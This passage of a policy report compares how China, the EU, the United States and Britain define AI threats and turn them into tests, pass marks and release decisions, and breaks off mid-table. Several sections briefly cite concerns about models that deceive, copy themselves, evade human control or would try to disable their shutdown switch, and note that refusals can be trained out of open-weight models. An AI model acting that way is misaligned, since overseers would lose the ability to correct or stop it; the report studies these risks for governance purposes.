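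Most of the rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and legislators approved the delay in 2026. Rules for uses such as recruitment and education now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

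The delay is further evidence that the EU has not securitized AI, at least in its product rules. Politicians who believed that Europe's survival depended on those rules would be unlikely to have waited sixteen months for standards committees to finish their work. The delay also means that the Commission can now act against a model that might help someone make a weapon, while many of the duties meant to stop a program from treating job applicants unfairly do not yet apply. The EU's timetable has temporarily given weapons priority over bias, much as a minister's announcement did in Britain, though EU law still covers both.

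### The four governments compared

All four governments now name AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI help with weapons of mass destruction as dangers, even though they want to protect different things. This agreement counts against the strictest version of the view that different fears block shared standards, under which governments would already disagree about hazards. It only weakly supports the opposite view, because adding a hazard to a list takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets. The table shows each government's main emphasis in late 2026 and omits many of the disagreements within governments.

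| Government | Referent object | Named threat | Lead body | Preferred measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Party rule and public order; also human survival | Hostile foreign forces, technological dependence, loss of control | Cyberspace Administration, with the Ministry of State Security on political threats | State supervision alongside rapid adoption |
| United States | National security and the American lead in AI | China, dangerous models, excessive regulation | White House, with CAISI as tester | Export controls and voluntary testing |
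| United Kingdom | The British people and their way of life; also human control of AI | Hostile states, criminals, self-improving AI | Prime minister's Cabinet committee, with UK AISI as tester | Voluntary testing, cyber legislation and a G20 agreement |
| European Union | Health, safety and fundamental rights; also public security and society as a whole | Harmful AI products and systemic risk from the most capable models | European Commission | Binding law with fines |

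## What measured comparisons of official texts show

When policies are compared by quotation, the result depends on which quotations the writer chooses. Qing Yuan's sentence on human survival and Biden's clause on models that evade human control make Beijing and Washington sound alike, while Chen Yixin's essay and Vance's Paris speech make agreement look hopeless. Several groups of researchers have tried to limit this selectivity by coding whole collections of documents line by line or by counting words with software. Their results conflict. Two researchers concluded that the EU, the United States and China regulate three different things under the same name, but others found many of the same catastrophes described in American and Chinese texts. None of the main comparisons covers British policy.

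### The words around "safety"

The strongest evidence of difference is a map of word associations that two researchers published in January 2026. They gathered official EU, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and, within each collection, counted two words as occurring together if both appeared in any stretch of 15 words. The idea is that the words usually found near a term show what officials mean by it. If "safety" often appears near "brakes", for example, the writers probably mean vehicle safety.

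Common words often meet by accident. To allow for this, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / [ −log₂ P(x, y) ]

Here P(x) is the share of all windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 1 means the words never appear apart, and 0 means they appear together as often as they would by chance. A negative score means they appear together less often than that, and the researchers left such pairs out of their map.

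In the EU texts, the nearest neighbour of "safety" is "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it is "robustness" (0.383), meaning a system's ability to keep working under difficult conditions, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the nearest neighbour of anquan is "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226). The researchers conclude that safety means freedom from injury in the EU, good engineering in the United States and social order in China.

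In the EU texts, the words with the best-connected neighbours name steps in certifying a product, such as conformity assessment. In the American texts, they name areas where people use AI, such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, they concern AI-generated content.

The researchers call the result "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments share a vocabulary but govern different objects. On their account, the EU certifies a product, the United States improves a system's performance sector by sector, and China stabilises a piece of social infrastructure. They attribute the problem to the procedures that the word "safety" triggers in each place, rather than to officials misunderstanding each other or refusing to compare their values. No rule converts a finding about fundamental rights into one about social order, so in their view technical adjustments cannot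 align the three systems, even if officials sincerely want to cooperate.

Securitization theory explains how officials declare something a threat better than it explains what institutions do next. To fill this gap, the researchers propose that each institution turns the threat into something it already knows how to handle. The history of the EU's AI Act fits this well, since legislators dealt with AI through the kind of product safety law used for lifts and toys.

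If the researchers are also right about cooperation, differences in how governments define threats do block shared standards. But the researchers compare whole regulatory systems, and a shared test is a small part of such a system, as in the example of the invented States A and B.

### A result that may rest on one sentence

The American result is much weaker than its score suggests. The following calculation is this reference's own and uses the researchers' published counts. "Safety" appears in 280 windows of the American texts, "robustness" in 15, and both together in 14. If N is the total number of windows, the formula becomes:

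0.383 = log₂ (N / 300) / log₂ (N / 14)

The 300 comes from 280 × 15 / 14. Solving for N, the total number of windows, gives about 2,000, and the counts for "reliability" give the same total. By chance, the two words would share about 280 × 15 / 2,000 windows, or roughly two. Fourteen is seven times as many, which looks impressive.

However, the windows overlap. If the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word falls into 15 windows. The rarer words usually appear in 15, 30, 45 or 60 windows, which suggests that the researchers moved it this way. The whole American association between safety and robustness, which consists of 14 shared windows, may therefore come from a single use of "robustness" right next to "safety", counted 14 times.

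The same calculation for the other two collections gives the lower half of this table.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour of "safety" | Health | Robustness | Stability |
| NPMI | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Windows with "safety" | 1,626 | 280 | 2,294 |
| Windows with the neighbour | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Windows with both | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Total windows (calculated) | About 7,400 | About 2,000 | About 6,200 |
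| Windows with both, by chance (calculated) | About 213 | About 2 | About 50 |
| Fewest uses of the neighbour that would fill its windows (calculated) | 65 | 1 | 9 |

The European result is solid, although it partly reflects a stock phrase, because the AI Act repeatedly names health, safety and fundamental rights together. The Chinese result is only moderately solid. "Stability" has anquan nearby in 95 per cent of its windows, so the two are closely associated despite the low score. But anquan appears in more than a third of all the Chinese windows, so almost any word will often appear near it by chance. The Chinese term for "rights and interests" always appears with anquan in the same window, yet it scores only 0.225. The scores are too close together to show that anquan means stability more than it means rights.

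A stricter count changes the picture further. Suppose that only words with at least ten uses qualify. "Health" keeps its place in the EU texts. In the American texts the nearest neighbour of "safety" becomes "product", with a score of 0.192, higher than the 0.121 that "product" scores in the EU texts. Yet treating AI as a product is supposed to be the European approach. In the Chinese texts "grading", the sorting of risks into levels, would probably replace "stability". (Ten is an arbitrary minimum, and "stability" seems to miss it by one.)

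The researchers also describe anquan as a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones, but their figures give this little support. "Safety" has links to 14 of the 49 other leading terms in all three collections. Anquan also lies on relatively few of the shortest paths between other words, far fewer than "algorithm" or "R&D" does.

### Which documents went in

The single American use of "robustness" probably comes from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which lists "reliability, privacy, robustness, safety" among the qualities of trustworthy AI. In that list, "safety" shares 14 windows with "robustness", the word next to it, and 12 with "reliability", three places away. These counts match the researchers' figures exactly.

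Other evidence also suggests that the source is the same document. The most frequent leading American term is "automated system", with 209 uses against 69 for "AI system", and the Blueprint uses "automated systems" throughout. Its "sensitive domains" of health, work, education, criminal justice and finance nearly match the words at the centre of the American network. This is an inference from matching numbers, and another document could have copied the list of qualities. If it is right, the American column mostly describes a civil rights paper that appeared before the study's stated period, and would be a poor guide to Biden's 2023 order and even less useful for understanding anything Trump has signed. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said in the paper that the document was non-binding and did not constitute government policy.

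Even with a well-chosen collection of texts, a map of this kind would show almost nothing about catastrophic risk. None of the leading terms that the researchers list for the three collections names a weapon. A very long law may cover biological weapons in only two sentences, and the AI Act gives its examples of chemical, biological and nuclear risks in just one of its 180 recitals. A single sentence forbidding the release of any model that scored above a certain level on a virology test would matter more to a developer than hundreds of mentions of health, but it would barely change the map.

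*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a method better suited to such passages. It draws on a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description, so a short but precise passage on weapons would count even in a document mostly about something else.

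### A catalogue of 314 risks

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares documents by the risks they name rather than by word counts. Yi Zeng and colleagues listed every risk named in eight government documents (two from the EU, five from China, and Biden's executive order) and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They did this by hand because language models might have invented categories. They found 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four.

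At the level of 45 categories, the EU and Chinese documents each cover 23. Biden's order covers either 20 or 16, as the paper by Yi Zeng and colleagues gives both figures. Zeng and colleagues report that all three governments share seven categories but name ten, so the shared categories make up either 30 or 43 per cent of the EU's or China's list. They include discrimination, privacy violations, automated decisions and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, but not weapons. "Disrupting social order" appears only in the Chinese documents, and harm to workers, such as worse jobs or undue surveillance, only in the American one.

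Most categories are not common to all three governments, which appears to support the word map, but those that are shared often match in detail. On automated decisions, for example, all three governments mention biased algorithms, missing human oversight and mistaken decisions. Yi Zeng and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that governments could cooperate.

These counts depend on what qualifies as naming a risk and on which documents are included. The EU's 23 categories include those in recitals, which are not binding. Counting only the AI Act's mandatory requirements reduces the number to seven. Yi Zeng and colleagues wanted rules about what users may do, so they left out the policies in which AI companies explain how dangerous capabilities would affect a model's release. The omitted policies are the corporate documents in which weapons and cyberattacks get the most attention.

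People can also build one set of tests from several governments' lists. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the catalogue's 314 risks into a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. A government could use only the parts it cares about.

### Shared confidence that AI is manageable

Reading whole documents doesn't always turn up differences. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) examines how governments use AI policy to produce "ontological security", a state's sense of having a stable identity and a secure place in the world. The study is based on 31 American, Chinese and EU documents from 2015 to 2023, coded by hand. An official who presents AI as controllable reassures the public and confirms the government's role as protector.

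China, the United States and the EU all present AI as a useful tool whose risks people can manage, and they also treat it as a military capability. They differ over how to make it trustworthy. Chinese documents focus on fixing technical flaws so that systems behave predictably. American documents emphasize explanations that human operators can understand, and EU documents give human oversight more weight than Chinese or American ones do.

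The first of these two shared beliefs gives governments a reason to adopt common measurements for joint testing, but the second gives them a reason for secrecy. Schmid and colleagues found that the governments still saw one another as competitors or possible threats despite their faith in the technology.

### Searches for extreme risks

The studies that found the most agreement about catastrophic risks looked specifically for statements acknowledging them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes 27 public statements by officials and leading experts, eight of them from joint declarations. Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese terms such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment", and chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

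Wasil and Durgin found a warning by computer scientists at Peking University that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, and one by four American senators that AI might help develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They conclude that experts in China and the United States seem to share an understanding of some of the concrete dangers. One difference they found is that Chinese standards are concerned with content that violates "core Socialist values".

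This kind of search can show that an idea exists in both countries, but not how common it is. Wasil and Durgin say they did not aim to be systematic or to describe the debate over how likely such dangers are. Many of the speakers are not officials. The American side, for example, includes congressional testimony by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and by Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful comparison that also covers less dramatic subjects. The team coded 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. Sixteen of the 44 documents came from companies. The team graded the overlap on each subject as strong if nearly all the passages agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to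 different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; attacks on models to find flaws; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
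| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

Among dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" between Chinese and American documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the American documents mentioned them more. Both sets also described AI that writes malicious code or attacks computer systems. The team found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more in the American ones.

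These grades contradict parts of both earlier studies. The word map presents reliability and robustness as characteristically American ideas of safety, but this comparison found strong agreement with China on reliability and moderate agreement on robustness. It graded agreement on privacy as weak, although the catalogue of 314 risks lists privacy violations among the shared categories. The conflict over privacy is probably not a real one, because two governments can both name privacy, which is enough for a catalogue, and still define it or weigh it differently.

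The grades depend on judgement. Two members of the team graded each overlap separately and settled their differences by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often they had agreed. Grading by software would not have removed the problem. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five language models compare ten public documents in pairs and score their similarity. The scores varied substantially with the model used. Three human experts who checked two of the pairs largely agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs.

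The study's age is a bigger weakness. Siddiqui and colleagues coded the documents between April and June 2024, and their American evidence relies heavily on Biden's revoked executive order, although most of the hazards in it also appear in Trump's Action Plan. The results may now understate the overlap, because China's TC260 Framework 3.0 discusses loss of control at much greater length than the Chinese documents of 2024 did.

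### One Chinese standard in three studies

Three of these groups took different things from the same document, TC260's safety requirements for generative AI services from early 2024. Yi Zeng and colleagues used its appendix of 31 risks in training data and generated content, such as ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. Siddiqui and colleagues noted its references to malware and to chemical and biological weapons. Wasil and Durgin quoted a clause that tells companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people or replicate or modify themselves. They also quoted a rule requiring companies to suspend users who repeatedly ask for illegal or "unhealthy" material.

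All three readings are accurate. The standard is mainly about controlling content but also contains a few lines on catastrophic capabilities. A study that measures what a document is mostly about will find a Chinese censorship rule that bears little resemblance to American policy, while one that searches for a particular danger will find it on both sides. This explains most of the conflict between the word map and the searches for extreme risks. The level of detail explains some of the rest. Schmid and colleagues compared broad visions of technology, and the governments look similar again at that level of generality.

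The searches are more useful for judging whether governments can share tests, because two governments don't need similar laws to examine the same capability. But the overlap they find is easy to overrate, because the clause on deception and self-replication calls for caution from companies without setting a test, score or penalty. TC260 also deleted the mention of chemical and biological weapons from a later draft, so this kind of overlap can disappear from one draft to the next. The searches show agreement about hazards but provide almost no evidence about the other four layers.

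The comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues is the only one here that covers how to test for threats, and the Chinese and US governments agreed less on this. Both wanted developers to evaluate models before and after release, using standard methods. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same group as gambling and pornography, whereas Biden's order focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet.

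Those are different test tasks, and one model can get opposite results on them. A chatbot that recites a dangerous reaction from an old textbook fails a content test, even if it gives an attacker nothing new. A more dangerous chatbot would pass the same test if it never printed a forbidden recipe but helped a beginner work out why an experiment keeps failing.

Laboratories' risk evaluations may be converging faster than official documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation by the AI Frontiers project that evaluations at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had become more like American and British ones and used some of the same methods, even though the countries' regulations had not converged.

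## How lists of threats become tests and pass marks

Of the four governments, only China has set pass marks for AI models, and they concern what a chatbot says. The EU requires companies to set their own limits for catastrophic risks and defend them to a regulator. American and British officials test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, but they have not published a score at which a model would count as too dangerous to release.

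### China's 31 risks

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document, contained the first version of the tests. The committee then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) uses "safety" in the standard's title, while the Chinese drafters' own English title uses "security".

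The drafters came from state bodies, universities and companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. They wrote the standard mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so the concern with political security begins with the choice of products. Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Fewest test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
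| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
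| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or critical infrastructure | 20 |

The company that offers the service writes the questions. It should keep at least 2,000 of them in its main question bank and update them every month. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of these (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

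The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, such as requests for separatist propaganda. The other contains questions it should not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The second bank prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The chatbot's answers must still satisfy the first group of rules.

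The scoring works as follows:

- People mark the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the main bank, and software marks the answers to at least 1,000. Each time, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions from the bank it should refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of 300 or more from the bank it should answer.

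Training data has its own pass marks. At least 96 per cent of a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, and so must at least 98 per cent of a larger sample checked by software.

The 2024 document put all these marks in its main text. The national standard keeps the 90 per cent mark there but moves the two refusal marks to an appendix labelled "for reference". The whole standard is only "recommended", but companies have to follow it in practice because they must hand over their keyword lists and test questions when they register a service, according to AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter by the research organisation Concordia AI. China Briefing (2026) reports that companies had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025. Intermediaries reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help with one filing.

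### Scoring an invented model

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Test | Questions | Result | Score | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, marked by people | 1,000 | 938 acceptable answers | 93.8% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Content, marked by software | 1,000 | 915 acceptable answers | 91.5% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | 288 refused | 96% | At least 95% | Pass |
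| Questions to answer | 300 | 18 refused | 6% | At most 5% | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it refused 18 harmless questions when the limit was 15, and a model has to meet every mark. The company can fix this by making the chatbot slightly less cautious.

Suppose that ten of the company's 2,000 main questions ask for help with growing a dangerous virus. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them. If the chatbot had previously answered those five acceptably but now gave expert instructions, its hand-marked score would fall from 93.8 to 93.3 per cent, and it would still pass that test comfortably. An allowance of 10 per cent may be reasonable for insults or factual mistakes, but one set of expert instructions for growing a virus could be enough for an attacker.

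The standard's 31 risks don't include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the company could also leave out the virus questions. A marker might count a weapon recipe as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but the standard doesn't require anyone to ask for one.

Refusals hide the model's abilities too. The company tests the chatbot with its trained refusals in place, so a chatbot that refuses all five virus questions gets full marks for them whether it knows nothing about viruses or more than a specialist does. This matters especially for models with downloadable weights, because a user can retrain such a model to stop refusing.

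Cyber capability is even harder to detect with a content test. A bank might legitimately ask a model to list the flaws in its software, but an attacker could use the same list to break into the bank's systems. The test would accept the answer in both cases because an accurate list of flaws contains no forbidden statement.

A pass therefore shows that the chatbot rarely produces prohibited content in reply to questions its own company wrote. Passing or failing gives almost no information about whether the model could help with a biological or cyber attack.

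### Chinese standards and frontier risks

The 2024 document warned about deception, self-replication, malware and weapons but gave no test for them, and AI Safety in China found that the final national standard omits the warning. The standard kept the minimum numbers of test questions for political risks.

One possible reason is that officials use the standard to register chatbots close to release, and offensive or politically forbidden answers are a common problem with these. Testing for catastrophic capabilities is also technically difficult. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework called for an "AI safety assessment system", but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the science of such assessments was still immature in China and elsewhere.

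TC260 created a working group on AI safety in March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory has published its own "red lines" and "yellow lines" for dangerous capabilities, but these are not national standards. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China. The group had 89 members that spring, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Siemens, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

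TC260's other standards and guidelines from 2025 and 2026 deal with parts of the problem:

- A planned mandatory standard for AI agents would require human intervention in high-risk operations, continuous monitoring and an emergency shutdown. SESEC says some participants objected that the technology was too immature for binding rules.
- A draft of July 2026 would sort AI applications into five levels by the probability and severity of harm. China Briefing notes that TC260 allowed 14 months for comments, until September 2027.
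- Guidelines from September 2025 explain how to classify and respond to AI emergencies.

An inspector could use the first of these to check that an agent has an off switch. But to learn whether the model would try to disable the switch, testers would need to put the model in a situation where being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. The draft on applications is similarly limited because it starts from how people use a product and how serious an accident would be. A hospital program might receive a high grade even if it were useless to a weapon maker.

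The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western test for catastrophic capabilities is version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-linked institute that had earlier tested for hazardous chemicals as illegal content. This version, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The newsletter AI Safety in China described this as a large expansion, because the results CAICT published during 2025 had covered only invented facts and the security of coding models. The newsletter also said it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of new risks and publish the results.

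CAICT's benchmark is not a legal standard either. Companies register for its tests, and participants receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The benchmark shows that a Chinese government institute wants to measure some of the same dangers as Western testers, but it does not yet give Chinese regulators a score at which they would stop a release.

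### The EU's four specified risks

The EU starts from catastrophic risks but lets companies set the numerical pass marks. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to companies that do not sign. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, hosts the relevant part online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

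Every developer that signs must assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including a model that makes it much easier to build or use such weapons.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, meaning help with large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, on a large scale or among important decision-makers.

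The last of these comes closest to China's fear of political rumours, but the two lead to different tests. A European tester could measure how often a model changes people's minds about an invented tax, whatever position it argues for, while a Chinese content test checks whether what the model says is acceptable.

For each risk, the developer first works out scenarios in which the harm could happen. It then gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm is. The code lists possible methods, such as question sets, attacks on the model's safeguards, and experiments that measure how much the model helps people. Developers must use methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", but the code does not prescribe a set of questions or a number of attempts.

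The developer must also define risk tiers, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can currently do, so that the developer decides which capabilities would be concerning before the model has them. The developer adds a safety margin for mistakes, including testers failing to bring out everything the model can do.

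On the 200 laboratory questions from the example of States A and B, one company might put its dangerous tier at 50 per cent with a margin of ten points, and treat a score of 40 as dangerous. A competitor might put the tier at 70 per cent with the same margin, and add no further safeguards before selling a model that scores 55. Both could comply with the code, provided each can justify its choice.

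Developers have freedom over their tiers, but one that signs may proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold, restrict or withdraw it where necessary. It must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework and a report justifying each release. The AI Office can therefore see when two companies use very different tiers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order changes under the Act.

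Unlike tests under the Chinese standard, tests under the code include attempts to get past a model's refusals. After releasing a model, companies must generally give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. Companies can delay publication by 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, for example if the details would make an attack easier.

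Two provisions could allow the use of tests from other countries. Developers must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and from international initiatives that the office endorses for this purpose. The code gives the network of AI safety institutes as an example of such an initiative. Developers may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the code's requirements. The EU could therefore accept a shared biology test without changing the AI Act, although each company would still decide which score counts as dangerous.

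The chairs who led the drafting worried less about the text than about who would enforce it. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recommended copying UK AISI's hiring methods, including recruiting trips to California. They noted that UK AISI had attracted leading experts even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

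CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with companies. The frontier model reviews in Trump's June 2026 order are also voluntary. Biden's order had required companies to report test results, but that requirement ended with the order. As of early December 2026, no general federal law required a company to let the government test a model before release.

Some duties have become binding in California, where many leading AI companies are based. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, follow what they publish and report serious safety incidents. The law covers the risk that a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.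 Developers must explain the thresholds they use, but they choose those thresholds themselves, as in Europe.

Federal standards work is also moving towards methods that organisations adapt for themselves. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, asked for comments on a draft four-stage method for building evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations would design tests around their own aims instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". This would help a hospital or a bank, but two governments that want comparable results on virology would still have to agree on the same test.

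A separate group of companies, officials, academics and others began work that June on a framework for frontier risks, including cyber and biological threats (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Such standards are normally voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them.

The US government has no official pass mark, but it still temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models. Other companies have no published score they could use to judge when to expect the same. Foreign testers can compare a US measurement with their own, but they can't use it to predict such a decision.

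UK AISI has experienced testers and early access to many models, but that access depends on companies agreeing to it. The inspection clause that the government proposed in October had not become law by early December. Reynolds's rejection of mandatory independent tests makes a general testing requirement unlikely for now. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has published a score that a model must stay below to be released.

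### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race has weakened risk thresholds. They are mainly concerned with the use of general-purpose models in defence and critical infrastructure.

Their model of a proper threshold comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the dangers people accept in ordinary life. Engineers can compare a reactor's design with this limit on the harm society will tolerate. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks and elected institutions should decide which ones to accept.

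Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now persuade officials to accept AI systems that would fail the older tests for military equipment, by invoking a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. They think this harms national security, because unreliable models cause mistakes and have flaws that enemies can exploit. They also criticise AI researchers for borrowing terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from engineering and loosening their meaning.

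This explanation partly fits the rules described here. Companies choose the tiers in Europe and California, and British MPs have complained that nobody has defined acceptable harm. But national-security language can't be the whole explanation. The EU justified its rules mainly by health, safety and rights, and still left the tiers to companies. In China, where security language is widespread, the state set precise pass marks and kept them. Biden's order asked for test results but set no pass mark, so Trump's officials had no official capability threshold to weaken.

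A defender of security-led testing could also reply that Starr's method needs information that does not exist for AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody knows how often a chatbot will help a terrorist succeed. Testers therefore measure whether the model is able to give such help and treat a high score as a warning. Intelligence and defence agencies can help because they know which details of a weapon are hard to find and can handle questions too dangerous to publish.

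Khlaaf and West reject the average person as a benchmark for whether military AI is reliable enough to use, because AI systems fail in ways people don't. Biology tests use human performance for a different purpose. They compare a model's score with a specialist's to show when the model has become dangerous.

This reply is convincing about the hazard and the test task but much weaker on the threshold. Secret knowledge of weapons does not give an intelligence officer or a company the right to decide how much danger the public should accept. Starr developed his thresholds during a nuclear arms race, which is also a reason not to blame security competition alone. Governments could let legislatures set the limits even if they feared China.

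### Where the rules overlap

The table compares rules and official testing programmes as of early December 2026. It lists China's registration standard, which companies have to follow in practice, separately from CAICT's voluntary benchmark.

| Layer | China | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 31 content risks for registration; deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse in CAICT's benchmark | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Mainly weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control |
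| Test task | Each company's own questions; CAICT's tests for volunteers | Developer chooses, using advanced methods | CAISI and developers choose | UK AISI chooses |
| Measurement protocol | Fixed minimum samples, with refusals in place | No fixed numbers; outsiders get access to less protected versions | No common public protocol | No common public protocol |
| Threshold | 90, 95 and 5 per cent, for content only | Developer sets tiers and justifies them | No official pass mark | No official pass mark |
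| Consequence | Results form part of registration | No release until the developer judges the risks acceptable; possible fines | No automatic federal consequence | No automatic consequence |

The EU, the United States and Britain all list weapons and cyberattacks as hazards. China's registration standard covers neither, which supports the view that different fears lead to different tests. CAICT's benchmark is evidence against that view. It includes several Western concerns alongside China's political ones, so a government can evidently run both kinds of test.

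The rules leave room for agreement on test tasks, since the European code allows any advanced method and CAISI and UK AISI can choose their own. Agreeing on a measurement protocol would take more work, because a Chinese result obtained with refusals in place would differ from a British one obtained without them, even if the questions were identical. For their results to be comparable, both sides would have to report at least one run under the same conditions.

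The four governments have little conflict over thresholds for catastrophic capabilities because none of them has published one. China's 90 per cent figure and a European company's tier of 50 per cent on a virology test measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully converted into each other. Officials could agree on how to produce a score well before they agree on which score is too high.

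Governments that fear similar threats have not imposed similar obligations on companies, even when they are allies. Britain and the United States share more of the EU's list of catastrophic risks than China does, but they mostly rely on companies to act on the results of assessments. China and the EU fear different things, yet both expect a company to complete an assessment before release.

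## What government testers measured when they examined models

Published test reports show more reliably than speeches which dangers a government will pay to measure, because testing requires specialists, computing time and access to the model. Most of the useful reports come from CAISI in the United States, UK AISI in Britain and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory in China. The EU leaves most testing to developers. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so testers in different countries can examine the same model.

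### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a cheap and capable model with downloadable weights. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, as the Action Plan required. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists four American models in the comparison: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

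| What CAISI measured | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
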